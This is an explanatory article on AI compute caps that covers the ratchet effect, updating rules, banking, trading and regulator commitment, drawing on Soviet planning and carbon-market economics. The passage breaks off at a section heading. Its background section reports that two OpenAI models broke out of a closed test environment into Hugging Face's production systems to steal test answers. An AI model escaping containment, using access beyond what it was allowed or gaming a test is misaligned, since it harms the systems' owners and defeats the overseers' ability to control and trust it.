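# How AI compute allowances should be updated: the ratchet effect and the rules that avoid it

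## What is a compute allowance, and why would it need updating?

A compute allowance is the amount of computing work that an AI firm may do over a set period, such as a quarter or a year. No government currently imposes one, but in 2026 several AI researchers and policy analysts proposed similar limits. A regulator that adopted such a limit would have to decide, at the end of each period, how much each firm gets in the next.

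If firms expect the regulator to base next year's allowance on this year's use, they have a reason to use more compute this year than they need. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which a firm distorts its behaviour today because the regulator will use today's results to set future terms. They know it from Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year, and so had reason to hold back. Under a cap, the effect leads firms to do too much instead of too little, which is often called "use it or lose it". No AI firm has worked under an allowance, so the evidence on how strong the effect is comes from other fields, where regulators have revised targets and quotas for years, and it should be applied to AI with some care.

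### Counting compute

Compute is the work that chips do when a firm trains, tests or runs an AI model. One way to measure it is to count arithmetic operations, which suits a single training run. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which triggers extra duties but does not cap compute. The other way is to count chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), which suits a whole firm because a data centre's operator can log which chips ran and for how long.

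Chips differ in speed, so hours on different chips must be converted into a common unit before they can be added. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip that does the same job three times as fast as an H100 counts as three. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log every job in GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that do most AI work), convert the total into H100-equivalents, and publish the result with the conversion ratios. Publishing the ratios matters because a chip's advantage over the H100 varies with the task, and a company under a cap would prefer the ratio that made its own chips look slowest.

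An H100 at full speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take roughly 2.8 million H100-hours. Real training runs need more because they reach only part of that speed. A firm that kept 100,000 H100-equivalents busy all year would use 876 million H100-hours.

### What a cap could limit

How much a cap restricts a firm depends on what the cap covers. A cap on single training runs limits the operations used to train any one model, but a firm can still do as many smaller runs and experiments as it likes. At half speed, a run of 10²⁵ operations would use less than 1% of the year's compute at the firm just described. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) also objects to restricting only training runs, because researchers keep improving their software while the big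 run waits. The gains go unused until the run is approved and then arrive in a burst, which Lifland calls a "software overhang".

A cap on a firm's total compute use covers everything the firm does with its chips, so nobody has to argue about what a given job was for. But it restricts safety testing and answering customers' queries as much as it does building the next model.

The third kind of cap limits the share of a firm's compute that goes to "capabilities" research, the work that makes AI models more able. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company with no limit uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Under their scheme, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%, so the chips keep running and earning money.

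But then somebody must decide which jobs are capabilities research, and companies would have a strong reason to relabel them. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting all work by AI companies as capabilities work would be a very simple definition that holds up against relabelling. That would in effect turn the share cap back into a cap on total use. But they prefer a narrower definition, because it leaves companies room to spend compute on safety and gives outsiders access to the models.

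An allowance can apply to a firm's total compute or to its research compute. The incentives are the same in both cases, as long as the regulator sets a quantity for each firm and later revises it.

### Why caps are under discussion

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm that followed inside the labs. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included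 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can follow. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately, and they thought competition prevented any single company from doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all companies slowed together, but any company that slows alone loses ground.

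IFP complained that the term "pacing" was vague, and months later Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still thought that no one knew what it meant or how to implement it. Compute limits are one attempt to make it concrete. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out the week after the letter, suggested that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. In November, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping the capabilities share at 15%. They roughly estimated that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI progress, by a year, but they had low confidence in any given detail. Slowing AI development means restricting one of its inputs or making firms use their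 inputs less efficiently, and compute is appealing largely because auditors can count it.

The US government has shown little interest in any of this. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. President Trump responded the next day. He acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Congress was divided and had not acted on the question, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

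At the end of the month, the president and the heads of major AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

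Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could push an AI bill through, though the White House may well be unenthusiastic about it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines such a law, with pacing as one of its five principles.

No firm-level compute allowance is currently in force anywhere. The binding EU rules for the most capable models require testing, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Several American states have also passed safety laws for frontier AI. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three of those laws called on the labs to pace development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's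 website (2026), which suggests that their own laws do not ensure this.

### Baselines and updating rules

A government that adopted allowances would need a baseline for each firm, which is the reference quantity from which the regulator calculates the allowance. Suppose the baseline is a firm's use in a past year, which was 125 units. If the regulator wants a 20% cut, the allowance is 100 units. The updating rule is the formula or procedure that sets the allowance for the next period. It can be as mechanical as repeating the last allowance or as loose as a yearly meeting where officials review the figures and decide.

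Renewing each firm's allowance unchanged would be the simplest rule, but it would work badly over time because AI firms grow at different rates. One may double its customers in a year while another loses half of them. With frozen allowances, the shrinking firm would have compute it couldn't use while the growing one turned customers away. New firms also enter the market. Staff of Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, two labs funded by venture capital, signed the July letter, and labs that young have little past use to go on. A rule based only on past use would give the next new firm an allowance of zero.

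Technical progress is another reason to update an allowance. If the allowance is set in chip-hours, better chips effectively raise it, since an hour on next year's chip does more work. Converting to H100-equivalents fixes this, provided someone keeps the ratios up to date. Better algorithms are harder to handle because they change what a given amount of compute can achieve. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the operations, an allowance of 100 units would do what 200 did before, and a regulator concerned about the pace of capabilities would want to cut everyone's allowance, perhaps sharply.

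The AI Futures Project expects this kind of revision. It proposes that the government measure AI models' capabilities and adjust the required compute shares accordingly.

These reasons for updating call for different information. Progress in chips and algorithms affects all firms, at least roughly, so a regulator can adjust for it by changing every allowance by the same percentage, without looking at any one firm's conduct. Growth differs from firm to firm, as do the needs of entrants in their second or third year. To judge which firms need more compute, the regulator needs evidence about each one, and the easiest evidence to get is how much compute the firm has been using. Under a disclosure scheme like Dean and Larsen's, the regulator could receive that figure every two weeks, with an auditor's check and a separate estimate of idle chips. It would be strange for officials to ignore it,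 but once they use it to set allowances, each firm can influence its own next allowance.

### The rush before the start, and the incentive that keeps coming back

Firms could also game the system before the first period begins. Say a government announces in June that allowances will start in January, and that each firm's baseline will be its use from July to December. Every firm would then run its chips as hard as it could until January. That rush might be large and wasteful, but it happens only once, and the regulator can prevent it by choosing a reference period that ended before the plan became public. The AI Futures Project raises a related worry about a full pause on capabilities work: companies might "frontload" the generation of training data and save it for later. An earlier reference period would not prevent this, because the firm would benefit from its stockpile whatever its baseline.

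Updating gives firms an incentive to adjust their compute use in every period of the scheme. The regulator updates to take account of recent use, which a firm that knew the rule could have changed. This recurring incentive is the ratchet effect. The opening rush is a separate problem with its own remedy, which does not remove the ratchet effect.

### A firm that wants to use less

Suppose a firm has an allowance of 100 units of compute for the year. It has paused a large training run while its staff carry out safety tests, so it wants to use only 70. It expects to resume the run and want the full 100 again the following year.

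Such pauses do happen. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident caused the delay. The example exaggerates a little, because six weeks is less than an eighth of a year and a real company might give its idle chips to customers, whereas the firm here has no other work worth the cost of its last 30 units.

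Now suppose the regulator sets each year's allowance equal to the previous year's use. A firm that paused to run safety tests looks the same in the usage record as one that lost its customers. If the firm that paused uses only 70 of its 100 units, it gets 70 next year, when it wants 100. It could keep its 100 by filling the idle chips with low-value jobs, or with some of the capabilities research the cap was meant to limit. Running those 30 units costs money, so the firm has to weigh that cost against the value of the allowance it would otherwise lose.

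## What does a firm gain by using more today if its next allowance depends on it?

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out a similar trade-off for a factory in a planned economy. The paper derives a short formula for how much a bonus for beating the target is still worth to a manager who expects the target to rise. With the signs changed, the formula gives the value to an AI firm of using up its allowance.

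### The factory manager's bonus

The manager earns a bonus of b for each unit of output above the target. Every year the planner moves the target by a share λ of the gap between the factory's output and its target:

next target = target + λ × (output − target)

With λ = 1, next year's target equals this year's output. With λ = 0.5, a factory that makes 110 units against a target of 100 gets a target of 105.

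Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and then returns to the old plan. The extra unit adds b to this year's bonus, but it also raises next year's target by λ, which cuts that year's bonus by λb. The target then falls back towards its old path because output has returned to its old level. With λ = 0.5, the target is 0.5 units higher next year, 0.25 the year after, then 0.125, and so on.

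Those increases add up to exactly one unit for any λ above zero. So the planner eventually takes back the whole bonus, quickly if λ is large and slowly if it is small. The manager gains only because the bonus comes before the losses.

How much that delay is worth depends on the discount rate r, the yearly return the manager could earn elsewhere. A loss of 1 next year counts as 1/(1+r) today, and a loss of 1 in two years counts as 1/(1+r)². The lost bonuses then come to:

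b × [λ/(1+r) + λ(1−λ)/(1+r)² + λ(1−λ)²/(1+r)³ + …] = b × λ/(r+λ)

Subtracting this from b leaves what the manager really earns for the extra unit:

effective bonus = b/(1 + λ/r)

At a discount rate of 10% and λ = 0.5, the effective bonus is b/6. A manager with a nominal bonus of one rouble per unit effectively earns about 17 kopecks for each extra unit, and stops raising output once another unit takes more than that amount's worth of effort.

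*Motivational and Information Aspects of the Reward Systems* (Wang 1993), a thesis on Chinese state enterprises, restates the model and explains its limiting cases. The effective bonus equals the full b if the planner ignores past results (λ = 0), and it approaches b if the manager cares very little about the future (a very high r). Weitzman also let λ vary at random from year to year. The formula then uses the average λ the manager expects, so the manager doesn't need to know the planner's exact rule. This matters for AI because a regulator might revise allowances at a yearly meeting without publishing a formula, and firms would still form a view of how much their usage figures count.

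The result depends on the details of the bonus. Keren, Miller and Thornton, in *The Ratchet*, found that under the standard Soviet scheme the ratchet usually pushes output below full capacity, but not always. As Wang explains, their manager gets a lump sum for reaching the target and so always tries to reach one that is feasible. In a year when the factory's capacity turns out very large or very small, the manager may run it at full capacity. Wang also reports an explanation for the difference from Weitzman's result, which is that Weitzman left out capacity limits and gave the manager an endless horizon and a dislike of effort. Capacity limits apply to AI firms too, since a firm that already runs every chip it has cannot raise its use this year, whatever it would gain next year.

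### The same sum under a cap

Put the allowance in place of the target and use in place of output, and the planner's rule becomes:

next allowance = (1−λ) × allowance + λ × use

As with a factory's output and its targets, one more unit of use raises next year's allowance by λ, the following year's by λ(1−λ), and so on. These increases eventually add up to one unit. An AI firm gains from them because it wants a high allowance, whereas a factory manager wants a low target.

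To put a value on that gain, suppose that firms can buy and sell allowances at a price that stays the same from year to year. The return on use, which is the present value of the future allowances a firm gains by using one more unit today, as a fraction of that unit's price, is then:

return on use = λ/(r+λ)

| λ | Return on use (r = 10%) | Net cost of using one unit, as a share of its price |
|---|---|---|
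| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The last column uses the formula for the effective bonus, with the price in place of b. At λ = 0.5, a firm that uses an allowance with a market price of $6 receives future allowances worth $5, so its net cost is $1.

Lowering λ, the weight on recent use, reduces the firm's incentive to use more today, but less than proportionally. Even at λ = 0.2 the firm gets back two thirds of the price, because a lower weight makes the increase in its allowance smaller but also makes it last longer. To cut the return to half, the regulator would have to set λ equal to the discount rate of 0.1, passing on only a tenth of each gap between use and allowance.

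The return is also higher if the regulator updates allowances more often or if their price is rising. If the regulator applies λ = 0.5 every quarter instead of every year, the firm gets its reward sooner, and the return rises from 0.83 to about 0.95. If the price rises by 5% a year, future allowances are worth more than today's, and the return with annual updates at λ = 0.5 is 0.91. If the price rises by 10% a year, as fast as the discount rate, the return is 1 and using an allowance costs the firm nothing beyond running the chips. With a fixed cap and fast-growing demand for AI, prices could well rise that fast.

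The AI firm that paused its training run needs only 70 of its 100 units. With λ = 0.5, using 70 cuts its next allowance to 85. The firm then wants 100 units again, so it buys the missing 15. The regulator counts all 100 as use, so the allowance rises to 92.5, then 96.25, and so on. The firm therefore buys 15 units, then 7.5, then 3.75, and so on. The present value of these purchases is 25 units, or 0.83 units for each of the 30 units it left unused.

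The firm can also sell those 30 units this year. It gains the price of 30 and loses the price of 25, so selling is still better than running worthless jobs. But a fixed baseline would let it keep all the proceeds, and updating takes away five sixths of that reward for using less. The firm will therefore run any job whose value covers the running cost plus 17% of the allowance price. Under a fixed baseline, the job would have to cover the running cost plus the full price.

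### What happens to the total

If allowances become cheaper for every firm to use, demand for them should rise, but a cap limits the supply, so the price rises instead. In the example, the price rises sixfold, to the point where one sixth of it equals the old price. Firms then run roughly the same jobs as before.

Neuhoff, Grubb and Keats (2005), in *Impact of the Allowance Allocation on Prices and Efficiency*, reached this result for the European Union's carbon market. The market opened in January 2005, and governments gave out most allowances free, first for a three-year phase and then for a five-year one. Companies could expect their emissions in one phase to affect their free allowances in the next. If each tonne emitted earns a fraction u of a free tonne in the next phase, the net cost of emitting a tonne is today's price minus the discounted value of that fraction. With a fixed total,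 and prices rising at the discount rate, updating multiplies the price by about 1/(1−u), or a little over three at u = 0.7. The net cost of emitting, which guides companies' decisions, does not change.

Numerical simulations in *Incentives and quota prices in an emission trading scheme with updating* suggest that the allowance price would most likely be several times the marginal cost of cutting emissions, unless the government auctions a significant share of allowances or hands it out regardless of emissions.

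So a tradable cap with updating can hold total use down as long as the total is fixed, but often it isn't. Neuhoff and colleagues point out that high prices can bring in allowances from outside the scheme or influence the political negotiations over the next cap. They simulated the British power sector with a fixed allowance price, so that the total could expand. With an updating factor of u = 0.7, updating halved the scheme's effect on emissions, because old coal plants stayed open longer to earn future allowances. Halving the factor roughly halved the effect of updating on power prices and emissions. An AI regulator that responded to complaints about expensive allowances by issuing more of them would be in a similar position, and firms might keep old chips running for the same reason.

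The price result also holds only if every firm has about the same return on use. Neuhoff and colleagues give the example of two identical regions, only one of which updates. Allowances flow to the updating region, which cuts its emissions too little while the other cuts too much.

The formula implies a similar problem between rich and poor AI firms. At λ = 0.5, a start-up that pays 30% a year for capital has a return on use of 0.63, against 0.83 for a large company that pays 10%. Both pay the same price for an allowance, but the start-up's net cost is more than twice as high. The start-up also has to find the cash for an inflated price now and wait years to get most of it back.

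### When firms cannot trade

A regulator might well forbid trading in compute, since it would not want the strongest developer to buy up everyone else's allowance. Without trading, the ratchet effect is much worse for a firm in a year when it needs less than its full allowance.

Suppose again that a firm uses 70 of its 100 units and gets 85 the next year. It wants 100 but can't buy the other 15, so it uses all 85. The regulator sees that the firm used its whole allowance and sets the next one at 85 too. Because the cap stops the firm from using more, it can't show that it needs more, and its allowance stays at 85 for good. The firm therefore loses 15 units every year because of one year of low use. At a 10% discount rate, that loss has a present value of 150 units, or one and a half years of its original allowance.

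Each unit this firm leaves idle today reduces its future allowances by λ/r units in present value, or 5 units at λ = 0.5. If an extra unit of compute in later years is worth $2 more to the firm than it costs to run, using one idle unit today preserves $10 of future value. The firm would therefore run a worthless job on that unit if running it cost less than $10. Its chips are already bought and installed, so the cost is mostly electricity, and filling idle units will usually be profitable.

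The loss of 150 units is an upper estimate in some respects. The firm would have spent those units on its least valuable work, so they are worth less to it than the average unit. The figure also assumes that the firm wants its full 100 units every year from now on. If it has another slack year, its allowance would have dropped then anyway, and at λ = 0.5 that second slack year halves what is left of the loss from the first.

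Without trading, a firm can never use more than its allowance. Its next allowance is an average of its current allowance and its use, so it can never be higher than the current one. It stays level if the firm uses everything and falls if it doesn't. If ten firms start with 100 units each, and each uses 70% of its allowance in one year out of ten and all of it in the other nine, the total allowance falls from 1,000 to 850 after ten years, even though no one decided to tighten the cap. Trading would let individual firms grow at one another's expense, but total use still could not exceed the total allowance, so the total allowance could not rise.

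This downward drift in allowances has nothing to do with how dangerous AI systems have become, though a regulator that wants a slower pace might welcome it. The cuts fall on firms that used less compute that year, including firms that paused for safety tests, and the cuts stop if every firm learns to keep its chips running.

To stop the drift, the regulator has to add growth from outside the rule, as Weitzman's planner did with a yearly term that doesn't depend on the factory's results. Suppose the regulator adds 5 units to every allowance each year. If the firm with the slack year goes on needing 100, its allowance is 90 next year, then 95, then 100, and it loses only about 13 units in present value instead of 150. But if its needs also grow by 5 units a year, it remains 15 units behind where it would have been, and the loss is 150 again. The added growth therefore helps firms with slow-growing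 needs most, and a fast-growing AI firm still has a strong reason to avoid a slack year.

### Holding back, overusing and appearing weaker

The factory manager and the AI firm face the same formula, but the manager holds back because a higher figure this year makes next year's terms worse, while the firm overuses because a higher figure makes them better.

Overuse happens outside the models too. American power plants in states that updated allowances used about 5 percentage points more of their capacity than plants in states that kept them fixed, according to *Updating Allowance Allocations in Cap-and-Trade* (2017).

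A compute regulator could give firms the same incentive as the factory if it tightened their allowances whenever their models became more capable. The AI Futures Project's proposal to measure capabilities and adjust compute shares could work this way. Suppose each extra point on the regulator's test permanently cuts a firm's allowance by 2 units. At a 10% discount rate, the firm loses 20 units of compute in present value for each extra point, so it gains by scoring lower.

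A factory can look less productive only by producing less. An AI firm may be able to look weaker while giving up less. It could submit an unfinished version of a model, put little effort into tuning it for the test, or schedule the test just after the regulator sets allowances. Selling the model limits this to some extent, because the firm wants customers to see how good the model is, and the regulator can read the same public results. That limit doesn't apply to a model the firm keeps for internal use.

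Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, describe the motive in a more general setting, where the planner has no fixed formula and sets new terms after seeing the results. In their model a firm has either high or low productivity, and only the firm knows which. The planner offers more generous terms when it thinks low productivity is more likely. A highly productive firm earns more on those terms, so it would like to appear less productive. They had state factories in mind, and nobody has tested whether AI firms would behave this way under a cap, but the model needs only a regulator that learns from results and offers harder terms to more productive firms.

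These incentives can combine. If a regulator raised allowances for firms that used more compute and cut them for firms with more capable models, firms would do best by using a lot of compute while showing little progress on the regulator's test. They might choose work that the test misses, or hold back finished improvements until after the test. The regulator would then see high demand for compute and slow progress, both of which would encourage it to loosen the cap.

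### Allowances that expire and allowances that shrink

"Use it or lose it" can describe two different losses. If a firm leaves 30 units unused, it may lose them when the year ends (expiry). It may also get a smaller allowance the next year because it didn't use them (baseline loss). A scheme can have either without the other.

Expiry alone does little harm. If next year's allowance is 100 whatever the firm does, the firm just can't use this year's 30 spare units later. It might as well run any job worth more than the electricity, but it has no reason to run one worth less. Baseline loss can make it run jobs worth nothing, because using the units keeps its next allowance higher.

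Banking lets firms carry unused allowance forward instead of losing it, but the baseline still falls. If a firm uses 70 of its 100 units, banks the other 30, and the regulator applies λ = 0.5, its allowance next year is 85. With the banked units it has 115, compared with 130 under a fixed baseline. The update has removed half of the firm's savings, and in general it removes a share λ of them.

The following allowance depends on how the regulator counts the banked units. If the firm uses all 115 units and they all count as use, that allowance is the average of 85 and 115, which is 100, and the slack year has no further effect. Banking then removes the reason to run worthless jobs, since saving a unit is better than wasting it, but the firm still has a reason to use compute too early. At λ = 0.5, each saved unit gives it only half a unit of extra compute next year, so it will prefer to run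 any job today that is worth more than about 45% of what a full unit would be worth next year.

If the regulator counts only the use that falls within the year's own allowance, the baseline stays at 85. The firm's 30 banked units then cover its loss of 15 units a year for two years.

Chips complicate this further because a banked allowance gives a firm only the right to compute. A firm that built a data centre for 100 units a year can't run 115 next year, however much allowance it has banked. It would have to use its banked allowance more slowly or rent chips from someone else.

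Firms also bank fewer allowances when using less today lowers their future baseline. Neuhoff and colleagues show that if companies would bank allowances under a fixed baseline, updating reduces the amount they bank and may eliminate it. They note that companies in the American sulphur market cut emissions early because they could bank the allowances. The equivalent for AI would be a lab that slows down for a year and saves its compute for later, which a regulator worried about speed would presumably like to encourage.

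### If the cap may not last

The calculations so far assume that the scheme lasts forever, which few firms would expect of a new AI law. If the government repeals the cap, a large allowance is worth nothing, so firms will value future allowances only to the extent that they expect the scheme to survive.

Suppose firms see a 30% chance each year that the cap will end. At λ = 1, one more unit of use today earns one more unit of allowance next year with a probability of 0.7. Discounted at 10%, that extra allowance is worth 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64 units today, compared with 0.91 if the cap were permanent. The chance that the cap ends acts like a higher discount rate, about 57% instead of 10% in this example, and the earlier formulas still apply with that rate in place of r.

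| λ | Return on use, permanent scheme | Return on use, 30% yearly chance of repeal | Loss per idle unit without trading, permanent scheme | Loss per idle unit without trading, 30% yearly chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 10 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.35 |

The chance of repeal matters most when the gains or losses come furthest in the future. At λ = 1 the return on use falls by less than a third, because the firm gets its whole reward next year. At λ = 0.2 it falls by more than half, so a low λ protects a regulator much better in a scheme that may be repealed than in a permanent one. The change is largest for the firm that can't trade, which loses about 26 units from a slack year instead of the 150 it would lose in a permanent scheme. That loss may still be enough to make it run worthless jobs on idle chips if electricity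 is cheap and compute is scarce.

Neuhoff and colleagues applied the same kind of discount to a scheme that had not yet started. Before 2005 European companies paid nothing to emit carbon, but they might have suspected that their 2004 emissions would count towards their allowances for 2008. Suppose a company put the chance of this at one half, expected a free allowance of 0.7 tonnes for each tonne emitted and a price of €20 a tonne, and discounted by a tenth a year for five years. Each extra tonne emitted in 2004 was worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.59 × €20, or about €4.10. AI firms that expect a cap may be making similar guesses about their use today, even though no government has published a rule.

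The discount for repeal is right only if the usage record loses its value when the scheme ends. A later government might introduce a new cap and set its baselines from the old logs, since no others would exist. A firm that expects this would see repeal as an interruption and keep protecting its record through the last year of the old scheme.

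## Why do regulators revise allowances when they know it distorts behaviour?

The planner in Weitzman's model follows a fixed formula. A compute regulator might instead decide each allowance separately, using a firm's compute use to estimate how much it needs. The regulator could also change its approach, whatever it had announced earlier.

Suppose such a regulator promises not to hold low use against anyone, and a firm that believes the promise uses 60 of its 100 units. The regulator now knows that the firm doesn't need the other 40. It could give them to a firm that is short of compute, or cancel them to slow AI development. The argument against revising is that it makes firms waste compute, but this firm has already decided how much to use this year, and revising now can't change that. Breaking the promise therefore seems to do no harm, and firms that expect this ignore the promise from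 the start.

Economists say such a regulator lacks commitment, meaning the ability to keep to a rule later, when breaking it would suit the regulator better. Much of the theory of the ratchet effect since the 1980s is about what firms do when their regulator lacks commitment.

### Sixty units or a hundred

Suppose a cap lasts two years and firms can't trade allowances. Each firm gets 100 units in the first year. Some firms need all 100 and others need only 60, and only the firm knows which. The regulator considers a 40-unit shortage as bad as a 40-unit surplus, so in the second year it gives a firm 100 units if it thinks the firm will probably need them, and 60 if not.

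A firm that needs 100 units this year will need 100 next year. A firm that needs 60 will probably need 60 again, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning a large customer whose work would fill the other 40 units at a profit of $10 a unit. One more unit of allowance next year is therefore worth $2 to it on average, or $1.82 today at a 10% discount rate. Running a worthless job this year costs $1 a unit.

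| | Uses 60 units | Uses 100 units, 40 of them wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waste this year | $0 | $40 |
| What the regulator infers | Needs 60 | Might need 100 |
| Allowance next year | 60 | 100 |
| Value today of the extra 40 units | $0 | $73 |
| Net gain from wasting | – | $33 |

The low-need firm wastes the 40 units because each one costs $1 and protects something worth $1.82. It would stop if running a unit cost more than $1.82, or if it thought the cap had less than a 55% chance of lasting into the second year. If trading were allowed, the firm would usually do better to sell its spare units than to waste them.

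Now suppose that 70 firms in every 100 need the full 100 units. The 30 low-need firms waste 40 units each, so the regulator receives 100 identical usage records. Economists call this pooling, because firms with different needs behave alike. The regulator still thinks that 70% of firms need 100 units, as it did before the first year, so it gives every firm 100 units, as it would have done with no usage data. The only effect of its freedom to revise allowances is that the 30 low-need firms ran 1,200 units of worthless jobs in total.

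If only 30 firms in 100 need the full 100 units, 50 of the other 70 waste compute to fake a high need, and 20 reveal their low need. If all 70 faked it, the regulator would expect most firms to need 60 and cut everyone's allowance, so faking would be pointless. If none did, a record of 100 units would prove need, and any one firm would gain by faking it. With 50 faking, the regulator sees 80 firms with records of 100 units and expects half of them to need 100 next year, so it is indifferent between cutting their allowances and not. It cuts the allowances of 36 of them (45%), just enough to make faking break even. Of those 36, 13 or 14 did need the 100 units.

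A regulator that could commit to next year's allowances in advance would do better. When 70 firms in 100 need the full amount, it could promise 78 units next year to any firm that uses 60 this year. The 18 extra units are worth $33 today, the same as the net gain from wasting, so a low-need firm has no reason to fake high need. The regulator gets 22 units back from each low-need firm, and nobody runs worthless jobs. In Weitzman's terms, this rule has λ = 0.55, and any higher λ would bring back the waste.

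Once a firm has used 60 units, the regulator has no reason to give it the 18 extra units and would do better to give it 60. The firm expects this and wastes the other 40 units, so the regulator ends up giving it 100 when 78 would have been enough.

### Making it expensive to hide

Freixas and colleagues worked out when a factory will hide its productivity from a planner who can't commit to future terms. Their planner pays the factory a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. A productive factory can hide by making only as much as an unproductive one would. It loses some profit in the first year but gets easier terms in the second.

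Whether the factory hides its productivity depends on how that cost compares with the later gain. It always hides if the cost is less than what it gains when the planner learns nothing from its output. It never hides if the cost is more than what it gains when the planner is certain that low output means low productivity. In between, it hides some of the time, like the 50 firms in the example.

The planner can make hiding more costly by paying a higher bonus in the first year, since a factory that holds back then forgoes more money. They prove that, if the cost of hiding does rise with the bonus, the best first-year bonus is never lower than the one the planner would pay if there were only one year, and is often higher.

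How much higher the price must be depends on how much the factories' productivity differs. In the worked example, production costs rise with the square of output. If one type of factory has a productivity of 100 and the other 60, and the discount rate is 10%, the formula implies that the planner has to pay about 1.5 times what a unit of output is worth to it before every productive factory reveals its type. (That worth allows for the cost of raising public money.) If the productivities are 100 and 90, the planner has to pay three times what the output is worth. If the scheme lasted only one year, it would pay less than the output is worth. When the two types are as close as 100 and 90, the planner learns too little by telling them apart to justify the price, so it is better off letting them pool.

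Under a compute cap, the equivalent would be a charge on use. In the example, a fee of more than 82 cents a unit would raise the cost of wasting a unit above $1.82, and low-need firms would stop wasting compute. But revealing those firms' true needs this way would also charge an honest firm that needs its full 100 units more than $82 for compute it was always going to use.

Freixas and colleagues show that the planner may use a harsher method, setting first-year terms that only the productive factory can accept, so that the unproductive one stops producing. In a single year the planner would want both to operate. Over two years the planner can do better by shutting out the weaker one, because a productive factory is less willing to hide its productivity if hiding means producing nothing.

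### Taking a generous contract and leaving

If firms have only two possible levels of efficiency, a high enough bonus can always make them reveal which they have. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) shows that this fails when efficiency can take any value in a range. In its model, a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two years, and the firm can quit after the first. The regulator sees what the project cost but can't tell whether a low cost came from an efficient firm or from hard work. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-year contract gets every firm to reveal how efficient it is.

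Suppose a first-year contract revealed exactly how efficient a firm was. The regulator would then set second-year terms that left the firm with no profit, so the firm would like to look slightly less efficient than it is. Doing so costs almost nothing this year, because the firm's profit is nearly flat around its best choice, but it brings the full benefit next year. For example, if the contract pays a fixed price and the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, appearing 0.1 units less efficient costs the firm 0.005 this year and earns it about 0.09, in present value, next year.

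To stop efficient firms from hiding their low costs, the regulator has to pay a premium in the first year to firms that reveal them. But a premium large enough to do this always attracts slightly less efficient firms, which work unusually hard for one year, collect the premium, and quit before the tough second-year terms arrive. Later papers call this the "take the money and run" strategy.

So some firms must pool, and Laffont and Tirole find that usually many do. If the regulator is only slightly uncertain about efficiency, the best simple contract sets one cost target for everybody. The most efficient firms then put in too little effort and the least efficient too much. A regulator can instead sort firms into groups by offering several targets, but the targets must be far apart. With the quadratic effort costs above and a 10% discount rate, any two targets must differ by at least 0.91 times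 the total cost saving that an efficient firm would ideally make.

If this carries over to compute, a regulator without commitment could at most sort firms into a few broad classes, and could not fit allowances closely to each firm's needs. The comparison is loose, because the regulator in the original setting pays firms money, while a compute regulator allocates compute.

The same difference explains why a regulator in their model that could bind itself would offer the same contract in both years and ignore everything it learned in the first. It can do this because a menu of payments already sorts the firms within a single year. In the 60-or-100 example, the regulator can sort firms only through next year's allowance, so the best rule it could commit to uses some of what it learns.

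### Why regulators don't just promise

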